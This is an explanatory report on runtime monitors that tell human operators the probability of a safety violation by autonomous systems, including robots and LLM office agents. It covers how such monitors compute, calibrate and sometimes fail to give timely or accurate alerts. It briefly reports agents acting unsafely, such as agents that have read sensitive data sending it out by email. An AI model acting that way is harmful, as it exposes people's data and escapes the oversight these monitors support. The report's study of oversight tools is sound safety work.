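# Explainable risk estimates for autonomous systems: telling operators the probability of a safety violation

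## What a risk estimate tells the person overseeing an autonomous system

Self-driving cars, household robots, satellites and software agents act for long stretches without step-by-step instructions, usually under an operator, a person who can stop them, correct them or take over. No operator can follow everything such a system does, so engineers attach a monitor, a program that watches the running system and estimates the probability that it will soon break a safety rule. When the estimate passes a set level, the monitor raises an alert. The idea is older than today's AI agents. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen, 2017), a survey, describes an operator supervising an unmanned ground vehicle as it tries to escape a pursuer, and suggests that the vehicle could report its plan's probability of success to the operator.

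Suppose a user asks a household robot to make dinner, then leaves to answer the phone. The robot puts water on to boil and goes to fetch a package from the porch. A safety rule forbids it to stay out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The monitor computes a 14% chance that the robot will break this rule, which exceeds the permitted maximum of 10%, so it sends an alert. The example comes from *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026), which presents a monitor of the same name that calculates probabilities from recorded runs of the system. *ProbGuard* gives both figures as probabilities of staying safe, 86% against a required 90%. This report subtracts them from 100% to get violation probabilities, and states all later thresholds as violation probabilities too.

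The 14% is the probability of one exactly defined event, the safety violation, which here means being away from a lit stove for more than ten minutes. Only the time counts, whether or not the pot has boiled dry or anything has burned, so 14% is not the chance of a fire. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, a 2026 paper on building such monitors, notes that "risk" usually means the probability of a violation times its impact, and a violation probability leaves out the impact.

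The estimate also needs a horizon, the time or number of steps it covers. If the robot left the kitchen one minute ago, the chance of a violation in the next five minutes is zero, because the ten minutes will not be up by then. Over the next half hour, the chance may be considerable. By default, ProbGuard's estimate covers the whole remaining run, but a shorter horizon can be set.

The monitor alerts the operator when the estimated risk of a violation exceeds the permitted 10%. An alert is a false alarm if no violation was coming, and a violation that occurs without an alert is a miss. With a threshold this low, most alerts can be false alarms even if the monitor works perfectly. If an accurate monitor shows 14% on a hundred occasions and nobody intervenes, the robot will keep to its rule on about 86 of them. An operator who doesn't know this may well conclude after a week that the monitor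 is broken.

Alert precision, the share of alerts that a real violation follows (alarm researchers call it positive predictive value), also depends on the base rate, which is how often violations occur. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019), students sorted faulty products from good ones with the help of an alarm. Half of the products were faulty, and the better of the two alarms had a precision of 90%, which at that base rate means catching nine faulty products in ten and wrongly flagging one good product in ten. If an alarm with the same detection and false-alarm rates monitored a robot that breaks its rule on one trip in fifty, then over 1,000 trips it would catch 18 of the 20 violations and raise 98 false alarms on the 980 safe trips. Its precision would be about 16%.

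Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes two operator responses, compliance (acting when the alert sounds) and reliance (leaving the system alone while the alert is silent). For the user on the phone, compliance means going to the kitchen and reliance means continuing the call. As Wiczorek and Meyer describe, designers in safety-critical industries tend to set thresholds very low to avoid missing anything, and the resulting false alarms can make people slower and less willing to respond.

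### Why a probability and not a safety margin

Instead of a probability, a monitor can compute a safety margin, which is how far the system is from breaking a rule. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) does this for Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. It measures each planned trajectory against Chinese traffic laws written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities change over time. If the speed limit is 90 km/h and the car's planned top speed is 85, the margin is 5. If a red-light rule starts to apply 2 metres before the stop line and the plan puts the car 8.15 metres from the line, the margin is 6.15. When a rule joins several conditions with "and", the rule's margin is the smallest margin among them. If the margin falls below a cut-off, REDriver changes the trajectory.

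The trouble is that a cut-off's units depend on the rule. A cut-off of 5 means 5 km/h under one rule and 5 metres under another, and it has no obvious meaning for a rule about whether the fog lights are on. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) gives an example of this problem within a single rule. A robot's position, on a scale of 0 to 10, must stay above 5, and its battery, on a scale of 0 to 100, must stay above 30. With the robot at position 6, the combined margin is 1 whether the battery is at 31 or at 100.

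Sun and colleagues had to find their cut-off by experiment, and their results were sensitive to it. In one junction scenario, the car obeyed the traffic-light law in 96 of 100 runs with a cut-off of 0.9 but in only 35 of 100 with a cut-off of 1.0. Many legal trajectories have a margin of exactly 1, so at the higher cut-off REDriver began altering plans that needed no repair, and the share of trajectory updates it altered rose from 3.6% to 42.6%.

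Designers can reduce the problem by dividing each quantity by its known operating range, as *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) also recommends. This puts the margins on a common scale, but they are still distances. A car one metre from a stop line has the same margin at walking pace as at 50 km/h, so the operator can't tell from the margin whether the car is about to run the light.

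Wang and colleagues ran ProbGuard and REDriver on seven simulated driving scenarios that end in a violation, and measured how many seconds of warning each tool gave on average before the violation.

| Scenario and rule | ProbGuard, threshold 70% | 50% | 30% | REDriver, margin 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Stop for yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 | 0 | 0 | 15.84 |
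| 2. Stop for red light | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 0 | 0 | 3.30 |
| 3. No collision (left turn) | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| 4. Stop for red light | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 | 0 | 0 | 3.53 |
| 5. Stop for red light | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 | 4.08 | 5.04 | 8.04 |
| 6. No collision | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 | 0.58 | 1.18 | 1.71 |
| 7. Stop in traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

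Wang and colleagues point out that a margin of 0.4 gave no advance warning in scenarios 1 and 2. It also gave none in scenario 4, though ProbGuard gave only a hundredth of a second there. The same margin did give some warning of both collisions, which illustrates the practical problem with units, that a cut-off that works for one rule can fail for another.

It is less clear whether using the probability gives earlier warnings. ProbGuard also raised an alert in every safe scenario used to check it at a 30% threshold, and in three quarters of them at 50%, so the 38.66 seconds in the table come from a monitor that raised an alert nearly every time. Only the 70% threshold produced no false alarms. At that threshold, ProbGuard warns earlier than REDriver's strictest setting in two scenarios, later in three and at the same time in two. Wang and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for REDriver,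 and since it is known to overreact at margins of 1 or more, its warning times at the strictest setting may be just as inflated. The comparison supports the use of a common scale reasonably well, but it is weak evidence for longer warnings. Even with a common scale, Wang and colleagues had to try several thresholds on safe runs to find one with few enough false alarms.

### Three things "interpretable" can mean

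Wang and colleagues call their probability scale "immediately interpretable", but the word is vague. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) argued that interpretability has no formal technical meaning. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) defined it as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, but this definition doesn't specify what the human should gain from it.

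Calling a risk estimate "explainable" can mean three things. The estimate may be easy to understand, as 14% is to anyone who can picture 14 cases in 100. It may be calibrated, meaning that about 14 in 100 of the cases given a 14% risk end in a violation. And it may be useful, meaning that the operator makes better decisions with it than without it. Weather forecasters have long distinguished the last two properties. In a 1993 essay on what makes a forecast good, summarised by the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, Allan Murphy separated a forecast's quality, or how well it matches what happened, from its value to the people who use it.

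ProbGuard's risk estimates are easy to read, but Wang and colleagues have not shown that they are accurate. In the left-turn scenario, the monitor gives a slow-moving car a 47.15% chance of collision when no vehicle with priority is ahead, and 56.78% when there is one. They learned the model from 30 recorded runs. By their own analysis, estimating such a probability to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes between 185 and 1,016 runs in the driving domain, and ten points is slightly more than the gap between the two figures. They describe the estimates as "well-calibrated", but their evaluation measures warning times and false alarms, and does not check whether about 47 in 100 turns with the 47.15% estimate end in a collision.

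Some monitors are designed to overestimate risk rather than underestimate it. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* defines a "cautious" monitor as one whose estimate is never lower than that of an ideal monitor. When such a monitor reports a 30% risk, an ideal monitor might report 15%. The operator can't tell from the number alone whether it is inflated, or by how much.

A correct risk estimate can also be useless. If the robot that breaks its rule on one trip in fifty has a monitor that shows 2% on every trip, the monitor is perfectly calibrated, but the operator can't use it to decide when to intervene.

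A subtler version of the problem arises when operators have information the monitor lacks. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that even a perfectly calibrated estimate can leave a rational person unable to make the best decisions. The estimate is right on average over all cases, but among the cases where the person is already worried, a higher estimate may go with a lower actual chance of a violation. A person who sensibly gives more weight to higher estimates will then make worse decisions. The paper proposes fitting the estimate to the person's own confidence as well as to the outcomes.

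A less accurate probability can help people more than an accurate one, in practice as well as in theory. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancer. They practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time, then worked without it. One group saw well-calibrated probabilities, another saw probabilities that understated the AI's accuracy, and a third saw only yes-or-no verdicts. Only the group that saw the understated probabilities became better calibrated themselves. Because the experiment tested learning, it doesn't show that an operator facing a live alert would be better off with a wrong number.

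Wang and colleagues tested the ProbGuard monitor on simulated cars and on a simulated household robot run by a language model. No operators took part, so there is no evidence on whether its numbers are useful to them.

### What happens when the estimate crosses the threshold

Wang and colleagues don't prescribe a response to a risk estimate, but they mention halting the system, alerting a person, and steering the system back towards safety. How much the estimate's interpretability matters depends on which response a designer picks.

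Stopping is the bluntest response. In the design of *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), any detected violation halts the robot, and the monitor rejects every later action, so the robot's planning software cannot override the halt. Stopping can leave tasks unfinished. Without a monitor, Wang and colleagues' household robot behaved unsafely in 40.6% of runs and completed its task in 59.4%. With a stop at a 10% threshold, unsafe runs fell to 2.6% and completed tasks to 10.4%. A stop can also come too late. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a robot arm that locks its brakes on an alarm. In some tests, the arm left its safe region within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had gathered enough evidence to raise an alarm.

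Automatic correction changes the system's behaviour so that it can still finish the task. Sun and colleagues adjust the planned trajectory, on average by less than a metre. ProbGuard's version for the household robot adds a warning to the language model's instructions and lets the model revise its output. At the same 10% threshold, 14.1% of runs were unsafe and 47.7% of tasks were completed. This recovered most of the task completions lost by stopping outright, but left several times as many runs unsafe. A designer can also combine responses. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026), a monitor for robots that work beside people, picks the least restrictive intervention that its safety policy permits at the current level of risk.

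Alerting a person is the most demanding use of a risk estimate. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the human oversight that European law requires of high-risk AI, points out that overseers can intervene only if they understand that action is necessary and have the control to carry it out. They also need enough time. *RESCUE* (2026) tests whether robot alarms come early enough by restoring the situation at the moment of an alarm and trying the available interventions to see whether any could still have saved the task. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) asks designers to write down the required response, its deadline and who is responsible for it for every condition they monitor. It also lists alert overload as one of the ways monitors fail.

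A risk scale with a plain meaning helps only when a person reads the number, because a brake or a trajectory planner can work with any number that has a well-chosen cut-off. The alert that Wang and colleagues built for their household robot goes to the language model that controls the robot, rather than to a person.

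## Defining the violation and computing its probability

Before engineers can compute a violation probability, they have to decide which event counts as a violation, what horizon the estimate covers, and whether it assumes that people stay out of the way. Two monitors tracking the same robot can show very different probabilities, both correct, because their designers made these choices differently. Engineers have to address severity separately, because the probability doesn't include it.

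### Event, horizon, intervention and severity

The violation has to be an event that a program can detect, so it may differ from what the operator has in mind. One driving rule that Wang and colleagues monitor requires a car to stop within two control cycles, a fifth of a second, once it is critically close to a red light. A car that takes half a second breaks the rule even if it never crosses the line.

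*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) presents a monitor for AI agents that do office work, such as preparing reports and writing to clients. It counts a violation when an agent that has read sensitive data does something irreversible over the network, typically sending an email. The monitor checks which tool the agent used but not what the email said, so it counts a violation even if the agent removed every personal detail before sending. An operator who reads "85% chance of a data leak" ought to know that the figure includes such harmless emails.

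People can disagree about even when a failure starts in robots that learn their movements from data. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, date a failure from the point where the robot makes an obvious mistake or gets so stuck that someone needs to step in. They used Gemini, Google's AI model, to find that point in video, so the timing of the failure depends partly on another model's labels.

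When a horizon counts steps, what counts as a step depends on the system. In ProbGuard, one step is a tenth of a second for a car and a whole action, such as opening a cupboard, for the household robot. The risk of a violation within two steps also differs from the risk at the second step. If the first violation has a 10% chance of coming at the next step and a 3% chance of coming at the one after, the risk within two steps is 13%, and the risk at the second step alone is 3%. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested how well AI models predict the risks that agents run, and asked about one future action at a time. A "safe" verdict for the sixth action doesn't rule out risk at the third. In this report, the risk over a horizon is always the probability of a violation at any point within it.

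The violation probability also assumes that nobody intervenes, so engineers must estimate it from runs in which nobody intervened. If a supervisor called the robot back whenever things looked bad during those runs, the estimate describes a supervised robot. An operator who sees a low estimate and relaxes would then leave the robot without the interventions that made the estimate low. The estimate can include the effect of automatic protections, as long as they will also be running when the operator uses it.

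*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes a risk monitor for autonomous vehicles that sorts events into classes by severity. Approaching an obstacle too fast is "minor", because the brakes may still prevent a crash, while a collision is "catastrophic". Each class has its own maximum acceptable rate, so a designer can tolerate frequent minor events and still react to a small chance of a collision. However, the classes don't change during a drive, and they are so coarse that a bump in a car park and a motorway crash both count as catastrophic.

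### How small risks add up

A risk that looks negligible at each step can be large over a whole run. If every decision carries the same independent probability p of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in n decisions is

1 − (1 − p)^n

because (1 − p)^n is the chance of getting through all n decisions without one. With p at 1 in 10,000, a hundred decisions carry a risk of about 1%, a thousand about 9.5%, and 10,000 about 63%. A car that makes ten decisions a second gets through 10,000 of them in under 17 minutes. To keep the risk over that stretch down to 10%, its designers would need a risk per decision of about 1 in 95,000.

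The probability of at least one violation depends heavily on whether the failures are independent. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 emails, and a detector that should catch personal data misses each one with probability 1 in 10,000. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one is 63%. If they all have one cause, such as a faulty update that disables the detector completely, either every email gets through or none does, and the chance is only 1 in 10,000. If exactly one email gets through in every batch of 10,000, the chance is 100%. Someone who knows only the per-email rate can therefore conclude only that the probability is between 0.01% and 100%.

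*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) computes an upper bound on the probability that an agent breaks a policy. The bound holds however the agent's uncertain parts are correlated. An operator should read a bound of 20% as "at most 20%", since the true risk may be far lower.

### ProbGuard's method, step by step

The compounding formula gives every decision the same risk, but leaving the kitchen with the stove on is riskier than staying there. ProbGuard, which first appeared in 2025 as Pro2Guard, estimates from recorded runs how a system moves between more and less risky situations, and uses this to predict where the system is likely to end up.

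A domain expert first chooses predicates, which are yes/no questions about the system. For the stove rule, Wang and colleagues use three: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for at least the permitted time. Each combination of answers is an abstract state. Three questions give at most eight states, and the expert removes any that make no sense. The unsafe state is the one in which the stove is on, the robot is out of the kitchen, and the permitted time has passed.

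The next step is to record runs of the system, translate each run into a sequence of abstract states, and count how often each state follows each other state. ProbGuard turns the counts into probabilities with a correction called Laplace smoothing:

probability of moving from i to j = (n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i)

Here n_ij is the number of recorded moves from state i to state j, n_i is the total number of recorded moves out of state i, and k_i is the number of next states the expert considers possible. The smoothing correction prevents the monitor from treating an event as impossible just because it hasn't happened yet. If the recordings contain 30 moves out of the "robot away" state, none of them to the unsafe state, plain counting gives a probability of zero. With three possible next states, smoothing gives 1 in 33, or 3%. This is a sensible precaution, but the 3% comes entirely from the formula,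 since no move to the unsafe state was recorded.

The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. A program called a model checker then computes the probability of ever reaching the unsafe state from each state. While the system runs, ProbGuard only identifies the current abstract state and looks up the stored probability, which takes 5 to 8 milliseconds for small models.

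ProbGuard adds a countdown for rules with deadlines, because a yes/no state doesn't record how much time has passed. For a rule such as "stop within ten seconds of seeing a yellow light", the countdown starts when the light appears and resets if the car stops. If it reaches zero while the car is still moving, the car has violated the rule. The model checker treats the countdown's value as part of the state.

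ProbGuard's alert for the household robot contains the probability of a violation, the rule at risk, the current abstract state, and the transition that creates the danger, with its probability. A person could read the same fields, perhaps as "stove on, robot about to leave the kitchen, 14% risk of staying away too long". This readability is one advantage of a small model with states that people chose.

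How much an operator should trust the 14% depends on how many runs the estimate is based on. For driving, Wang and colleagues calculate that 185 to 1,016 runs are needed. The lower figure matches Hoeffding's inequality, a textbook result, for estimating any single proportion to within 0.1 with 95% confidence: ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.1²) ≈ 185. For the household robot, they keep the smoothing and ask for a stronger guarantee that covers many properties at once, which requires 530 to 100,000 runs. The stronger guarantee is impractical for driving because the number of observations it requires grows with the square of a factor that measures how much small errors in the transition probabilities can distort the final answer. That factor is at most 481 for the household robot but between 10 million and 100 million for the car, which stays in the same abstract state more than 99.9% of the time. For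 driving, they therefore drop the smoothing and accept that unrecorded transitions get a probability of zero.

Wang and colleagues used 30 runs per scenario, for which Hoeffding's formula guarantees an error of no more than 25 percentage points. Reducing that to one percentage point would take more than 18,000 runs. Hoeffding's formula gives a worst case, but a less pessimistic calculation still leaves a wide range. If 4 runs out of 30 end in a violation, the observed rate is 13%, and a standard 95% interval (Wilson's) runs from about 5% to 30%. With so few runs, a 14% estimate is weak evidence that the true risk exceeds a 10% limit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and chose a small number deliberately to see whether the warnings would be useful with a realistic amount of data.

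More data won't help if the abstract states leave out something important. ProbGuard assumes that the current abstract state contains everything relevant to the future, and its sampling guarantees don't cover errors from a poor choice of predicates. Under the stove rule, for example, the answers to all three questions are the same for a robot that left one minute ago and one that left nine minutes ago. The monitor therefore shows the same violation probability for both, although the second robot has only one minute left to get back. A countdown like the one for traffic lights would distinguish them, but it would also create many more states, each with fewer recorded visits.

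Dhodapkar and Pishori, whose monitor also uses a Markov chain, tested this assumption on their AI agents. A model that used only the current state predicted the next one correctly 75.3% of the time. Adding the previous state raised this to 81.6%, and adding the one before that raised it to 83.6%, so the agents' history matters. However, a version of the monitor that also used the previous state detected exactly as many violations as the simpler one. The simpler version is therefore good enough for an on/off alarm, but this result is less reassuring for an operator who wants to read the percentage, since two models can agree on when to alert and still disagree about the risk.

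### A stove example worked by hand

The calculation can be done by hand for a small example. An invented robot has the stove on. It is in state A when it is in the kitchen and state B when it is away. At each step from A, it has a 0.90 probability of staying with the stove on, 0.07 of turning the stove off, and 0.03 of leaving. From B, it has a 0.6 probability of returning, 0.3 of staying away within the permitted time, and 0.1 of committing a violation. Turning the stove off ends the run safely.

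Let a and b be the probabilities of ever reaching a violation from A and from B. Each is the average of the risks at the next step, weighted by how likely each next step is:

a = 0.90a + 0.03b

b = 0.6a + 0.3b + 0.1

The first equation simplifies to a = 0.3b. Putting that into the second gives 0.52b = 0.1, so b is 19.2% and a is 5.8%.

Over a horizon of two steps, a robot starting in A can violate the rule only by leaving and then breaking it on the next step, which has a probability of 0.03 × 0.1, or 0.3%. A robot starting in B can break the rule immediately (10%) or stay away for one step and then break it (0.3 × 0.1, or 3%), for a total of 13%. Repeating the calculation for longer horizons gives the following probabilities.

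| Horizon | Robot in the kitchen (A) | Robot away (B) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 step | 0% | 10.0% |
| 2 steps | 0.3% | 13.0% |
| 5 steps | 1.4% | 15.0% |
| 10 steps | 2.7% | 16.3% |
| No time limit | 5.8% | 19.2% |

The robot is the same in every row, but the operator gets a different message. With a threshold of 5%, a monitor without a time limit raises an alert while the robot is still standing at the stove, but a monitor with a two-step horizon doesn't. An operator who sees only "risk: 5.8%" can't tell which kind of monitor is running, so the display needs to include the horizon.

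The other assumptions matter just as much. Suppose the recorded runs include a supervisor who prevents half of the violations by calling the robot back. From B, the violation probability per step falls to 0.05 and the probability of returning rises to 0.65. The same equations then give 9.9% instead of 19.2%. A monitor with a 10% threshold would therefore give no warning, even if the robot were running without the supervisor and its actual risk were 19.2%.

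Without the safe ending, the robot never turns the stove off and stays in the kitchen with probability 0.97. The violation probability with no time limit is then 100% from both states, because a robot that runs forever will eventually stay away too long. Dhodapkar and Pishori got the same result from their recorded agents. From the state they call "mild" risk, their model gives a 13% chance of a violation at the next step, 46.3% within five steps, and 100% with no limit. Their chain has no state for a finished task, and they describe the 100% result as every agent eventually violating safety if left unsupervised. They also point out that real agents complete their work and stop, so the useful figure is the probability of a violation within the expected length of the task.

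The same model also gives agents in the "mild" state a higher five-step risk than agents in the "critical" state, 46.3% against 29.5%, because it mixes different kinds of work. Within communication tasks, the five-step risk from "mild" is 85.1%. In system administration and debugging, it is below 5% from any state. Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore fit a separate chain for each kind of task, which makes the numbers more sensible but raises another doubt, about how much watching the agent adds to knowing the kind of task. Of their 357 recorded runs, 186 ended in a violation, and 180 of those were communication or data-handling tasks. A rule that flagged every task of those two kinds, without watching the agent, would have caught 97% of the violations and wrongly flagged 12% of the safe runs. On the 72 runs they kept for testing, their monitor caught 94.7% and wrongly flagged 11.8%. The monitor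 may well be better than the crude rule at picking the right moment within a task, but these detection figures don't show it.

An operator could still find this monitor's state useful, besides the percentage. The state consists of the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions are reversible. An operator deciding whether to let the agent send an email would probably want to see this information first.

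### Hidden states and deliberate overestimates

The stove calculation assumes that the monitor can tell A from B, but often it can't. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, by Antonina Skurka and colleagues, gives the example of an autonomous plane approaching a runway while vehicles move on the ground. The cameras give only noisy estimates of the vehicles' positions. A hidden Markov model handles this by computing the probability of each state given the observations so far, then averaging the states' risks weighted by those probabilities. If a blurry camera makes it 80% likely that the robot is in the kitchen and 20% likely that it is away, the risk with no time limit is 0.8 × 5.8% + 0.2 × 19.2%, or about 8.5%.

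The second source of doubt is the transition probabilities. Skurka and colleagues learn an interval for each one instead of a single value. Each interval starts out almost as wide as 0 to 1 and narrows as data come in, and the learning procedure collects extra runs wherever the final risk estimate is still imprecise. The monitor then reports the highest risk given by any model that fits inside the intervals. Suppose the violation probability from B could be between 0.05 and 0.15, with the probability of returning adjusted to keep the total at 1. The risk with no time limit then lies between 9.9% and 28.0%, and the monitor shows 28.0%.

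This works as intended in most of their simulations. In one, where a robot tracks another robot's position, a model with single values underestimated the risk in almost half of the cases, while the interval model almost never did. The difference is greatest in rare situations, where the single-value model is based on only a handful of examples and can be badly wrong in either direction. The interval model gives a wide interval and a high estimate in these situations. On the most detailed airport model they could test, however, every method gave estimates far from the correct ones. The proof that the monitor never underestimates also depends on the true probabilities lying inside the intervals. Skurka and colleagues prove that the intervals converge on the true values with unlimited data, but this doesn't show that the intervals contain those values after a few hundred runs. In a version of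 snakes and ladders with some variables withheld from the learner, the interval model underestimated the risk in a significant number of cases.

For an operator, the obvious addition is the whole interval. Shown "between 10% and 28%" instead of "28%", the operator can see how vague the estimate is. The operator can also distinguish a robot that is probably in trouble from one in a situation the monitor has hardly any data on, and those may call for different responses.

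### Bow-tie diagrams

Safety engineers often have a detailed idea of how accidents happen before they have any recorded runs, and they can set it out in a bow-tie diagram. Threats are on the left, accidents on the right, and the moment when control is lost is in the middle. Barriers on each side can stop the sequence. In Hartsell and colleagues' car example, the threats are pedestrians crossing the road and vehicles in the car's path. The first barrier is the neural network that drives the car. If it fails, the car approaches an obstacle too fast, and the remaining barrier is automatic emergency braking.

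ReSonAte's contribution is to update the diagram during the drive. The neural network is more likely to fail when a camera is blurred or blocked, or when the scene looks unlike its training images. The emergency brakes rely on radar, which works less well in rain. In the simulator, they stopped the car about 83% of the time in dry or nearly dry weather and about 6% in the heaviest rain.

The calculation multiplies the rate of threats by the probability that each barrier fails. Suppose a car meets one obstacle a minute and its neural network fails to slow down for 30% of them. In dry weather, the brakes fail to prevent a collision in about 17% of those cases, which gives 0.3 × 0.167, or 0.05 collisions a minute. A rate can exceed 1, so ReSonAte converts it to a probability with the formula 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the rate and t is the horizon. With the one-minute horizon that Hartsell and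 colleagues use, the probability of a collision is 4.9%. Over ten minutes it rises to 39% if conditions stay the same. In the heaviest rain, the one-minute probability is 25%.

Across 608 simulated drives, the changing estimates fitted the collisions better than a constant rate did, even though the constant was the true average, calculated afterwards. Estimates above one collision a minute tended to be too high. The simulated car crashed 0.83 times a minute on average, which gave plenty of collisions to learn from. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that random simulation would produce too few collisions for a finished product, which rarely crashes. The multiplication also assumes that no two barriers fail for the same reason. A loss of brake pressure would disable both the neural network's braking and the emergency braking, so multiplying their two small failure probabilities would give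 a result that is far too low.

A bow-tie monitor probably gives the operator the most detail. A display could show which threat is present, which barriers remain, and each barrier's current reliability. If the estimated risk jumps because the radar has failed, the operator can see the cause and slow the car down. The display could also show whether a fix has worked. In a test with an underwater vehicle, the estimated collision probability rose to 25% when a thruster lost power and fell to 15% after the vehicle redistributed the work among the other thrusters.

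### Learned failure predictors

All the methods so far need someone to choose the states or draw the diagram. When a large neural network controls a robot directly from camera images, it is hard to know what the states should be, and much recent work trains a second network to predict failures instead.

Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, come closest to estimating a violation probability as defined here. They use recent camera images to predict the chance that a small racing car will stay on the track for a given number of frames, and adjust the output so that it should match the observed frequency. Some of their predictors compute the probability directly from the images. Others first forecast future camera images and then classify them as safe or unsafe. The forecasting predictors did better over long horizons, although small errors build up from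 frame to frame and the forecasts become unlike the images used to train the safety classifier. The forecast images could also be shown to the operator. A picture of the car leaving the track is easier to grasp than a percentage, but a bad forecast may look just as convincing as a good one.

Other predictors produce a score between 0 and 1 that is not a probability. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot monitor on successful and failed runs. The target score is 0 throughout a successful run and rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed run. Suppose half of all runs fail, and halfway through there is no visible sign of which ones will. The chance of failure is 50%, but a monitor that fits its targets perfectly would output their average at that point, 0.25. The score works for raising alarms, because the alarm threshold comes from separate data, but a display that showed it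 as "25% risk" would be wrong. ReAP scores both the current situation and the one it expects after the robot's next proposed movements, so a display could distinguish an existing problem from a next move that looks dangerous.

For AI agents, the predictor is often another language model. The ones that Zhao and colleagues tested label a future action as risky or not, list the rules it would break, and give a written reason, but they don't give a probability. An operator could read this output without training, but the predictions were often poor. For several of the seven models, the share of risky actions they caught fell sharply when they predicted further ahead than the next action. Their overall accuracy could still look steady, because most actions are safe and a model that keeps answering "safe" is usually right.

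Podolinsky and colleagues also say that their failure score need not be a probability, but they give the operator a minimum for alert precision, the probability that an alarm is correct. Their monitor reads the internal signals of the network that controls the robot. They choose its alarm threshold so that, with high confidence, the false-alarm rate stays below one limit and the share of failures caught in time stays above another. They then calculate the minimum precision from those two limits and the base rate of failure. In their tests this minimum was between 58% and 71%, and it held every time on familiar tasks and in 70% to 100% of tests on new ones. The procedure also gives a useful warning by returning no threshold when it finds none that meets both limits, which happened in 4 to 7 of the 14 test set-ups, depending on the false-alarm limit.

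*SAFECAST* (2026) found that such detectors may warn late or not at all when the robot faces scenes or instructions that differ from those used to set their thresholds. The guaranteed minimum precision also depends on the base rate, so it falls as the robot improves, and a display that still shows the old figure is out of date.

Podolinsky and colleagues' monitor also selects the most likely kinds of failure from a list of ten, such as a bad grasp or a lack of progress. They suggest showing the top three and preparing for the riskiest. On new tasks, the top three included the correct kind up to 44% more often than a baseline that always guesses the most common kinds. An operator who sees that a bad grasp is likely at least knows to check the gripper.

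## Checking that the stated probability matches what happens

An operator who sees "14% risk" can't check the number against a single run, because that run either ends in a violation or doesn't. Checking calibration requires many runs with similar estimates, and a record of whether each one ended in a violation when nobody intervened.

### Grouping estimates and counting violations

The table shows an invented test of 1,000 independent runs, with one estimate from each.

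| Violation probability shown | Runs | Violations | Observed frequency | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 600 | 12 | 2% | 0 points |
| 10% | 200 | 30 | 15% | 5 points |
| 30% | 150 | 60 | 40% | 10 points |
| 70% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 10 points |

A reliability diagram plots the same information, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated monitor's points lie on the diagonal. Points above it, like those for 10% and 30% here, mean that violations are more common than stated. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers: The Triptych* (2023) adds consistency bands, which show how far a calibrated forecast's points could fall from the diagonal by chance. The bands matter because the same gap is stronger evidence of miscalibration when it comes from more runs. A calibrated monitor would produce a gap of 10 percentage points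 or more about one time in six with 50 runs at 70%, but only about one time in a hundred with 150 runs at 30%.

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of runs in each group. Here it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 10, or 3 percentage points. The average is this low mainly because the 600 low-risk runs have a gap of zero. If an operator got alerts only for estimates above 20%, every estimate they saw would be off by 10 points.

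The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, counting a violation as 1 and a safe run as 0. Lower scores are better. For a 30% estimate, the squared difference is 0.49 if the run ends in a violation and 0.09 if it doesn't. The monitor in the table scores 0.088. A monitor that showed the overall rate of 13.2% on every run would have no calibration error, but its Brier score would be worse, at 0.115, because it would give risky and safe runs the same estimate.

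Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, split the Brier score into parts, one of which measures miscalibration. In the example, that part is only 0.0025, so correcting every estimate in the table would barely improve the score. A designer therefore needs the Brier score to compare monitors and the reliability diagram to see whether an operator can take the stated probabilities literally. Even a perfect diagram doesn't show when the operator should step in, since that depends on the consequences of false alarms and misses.

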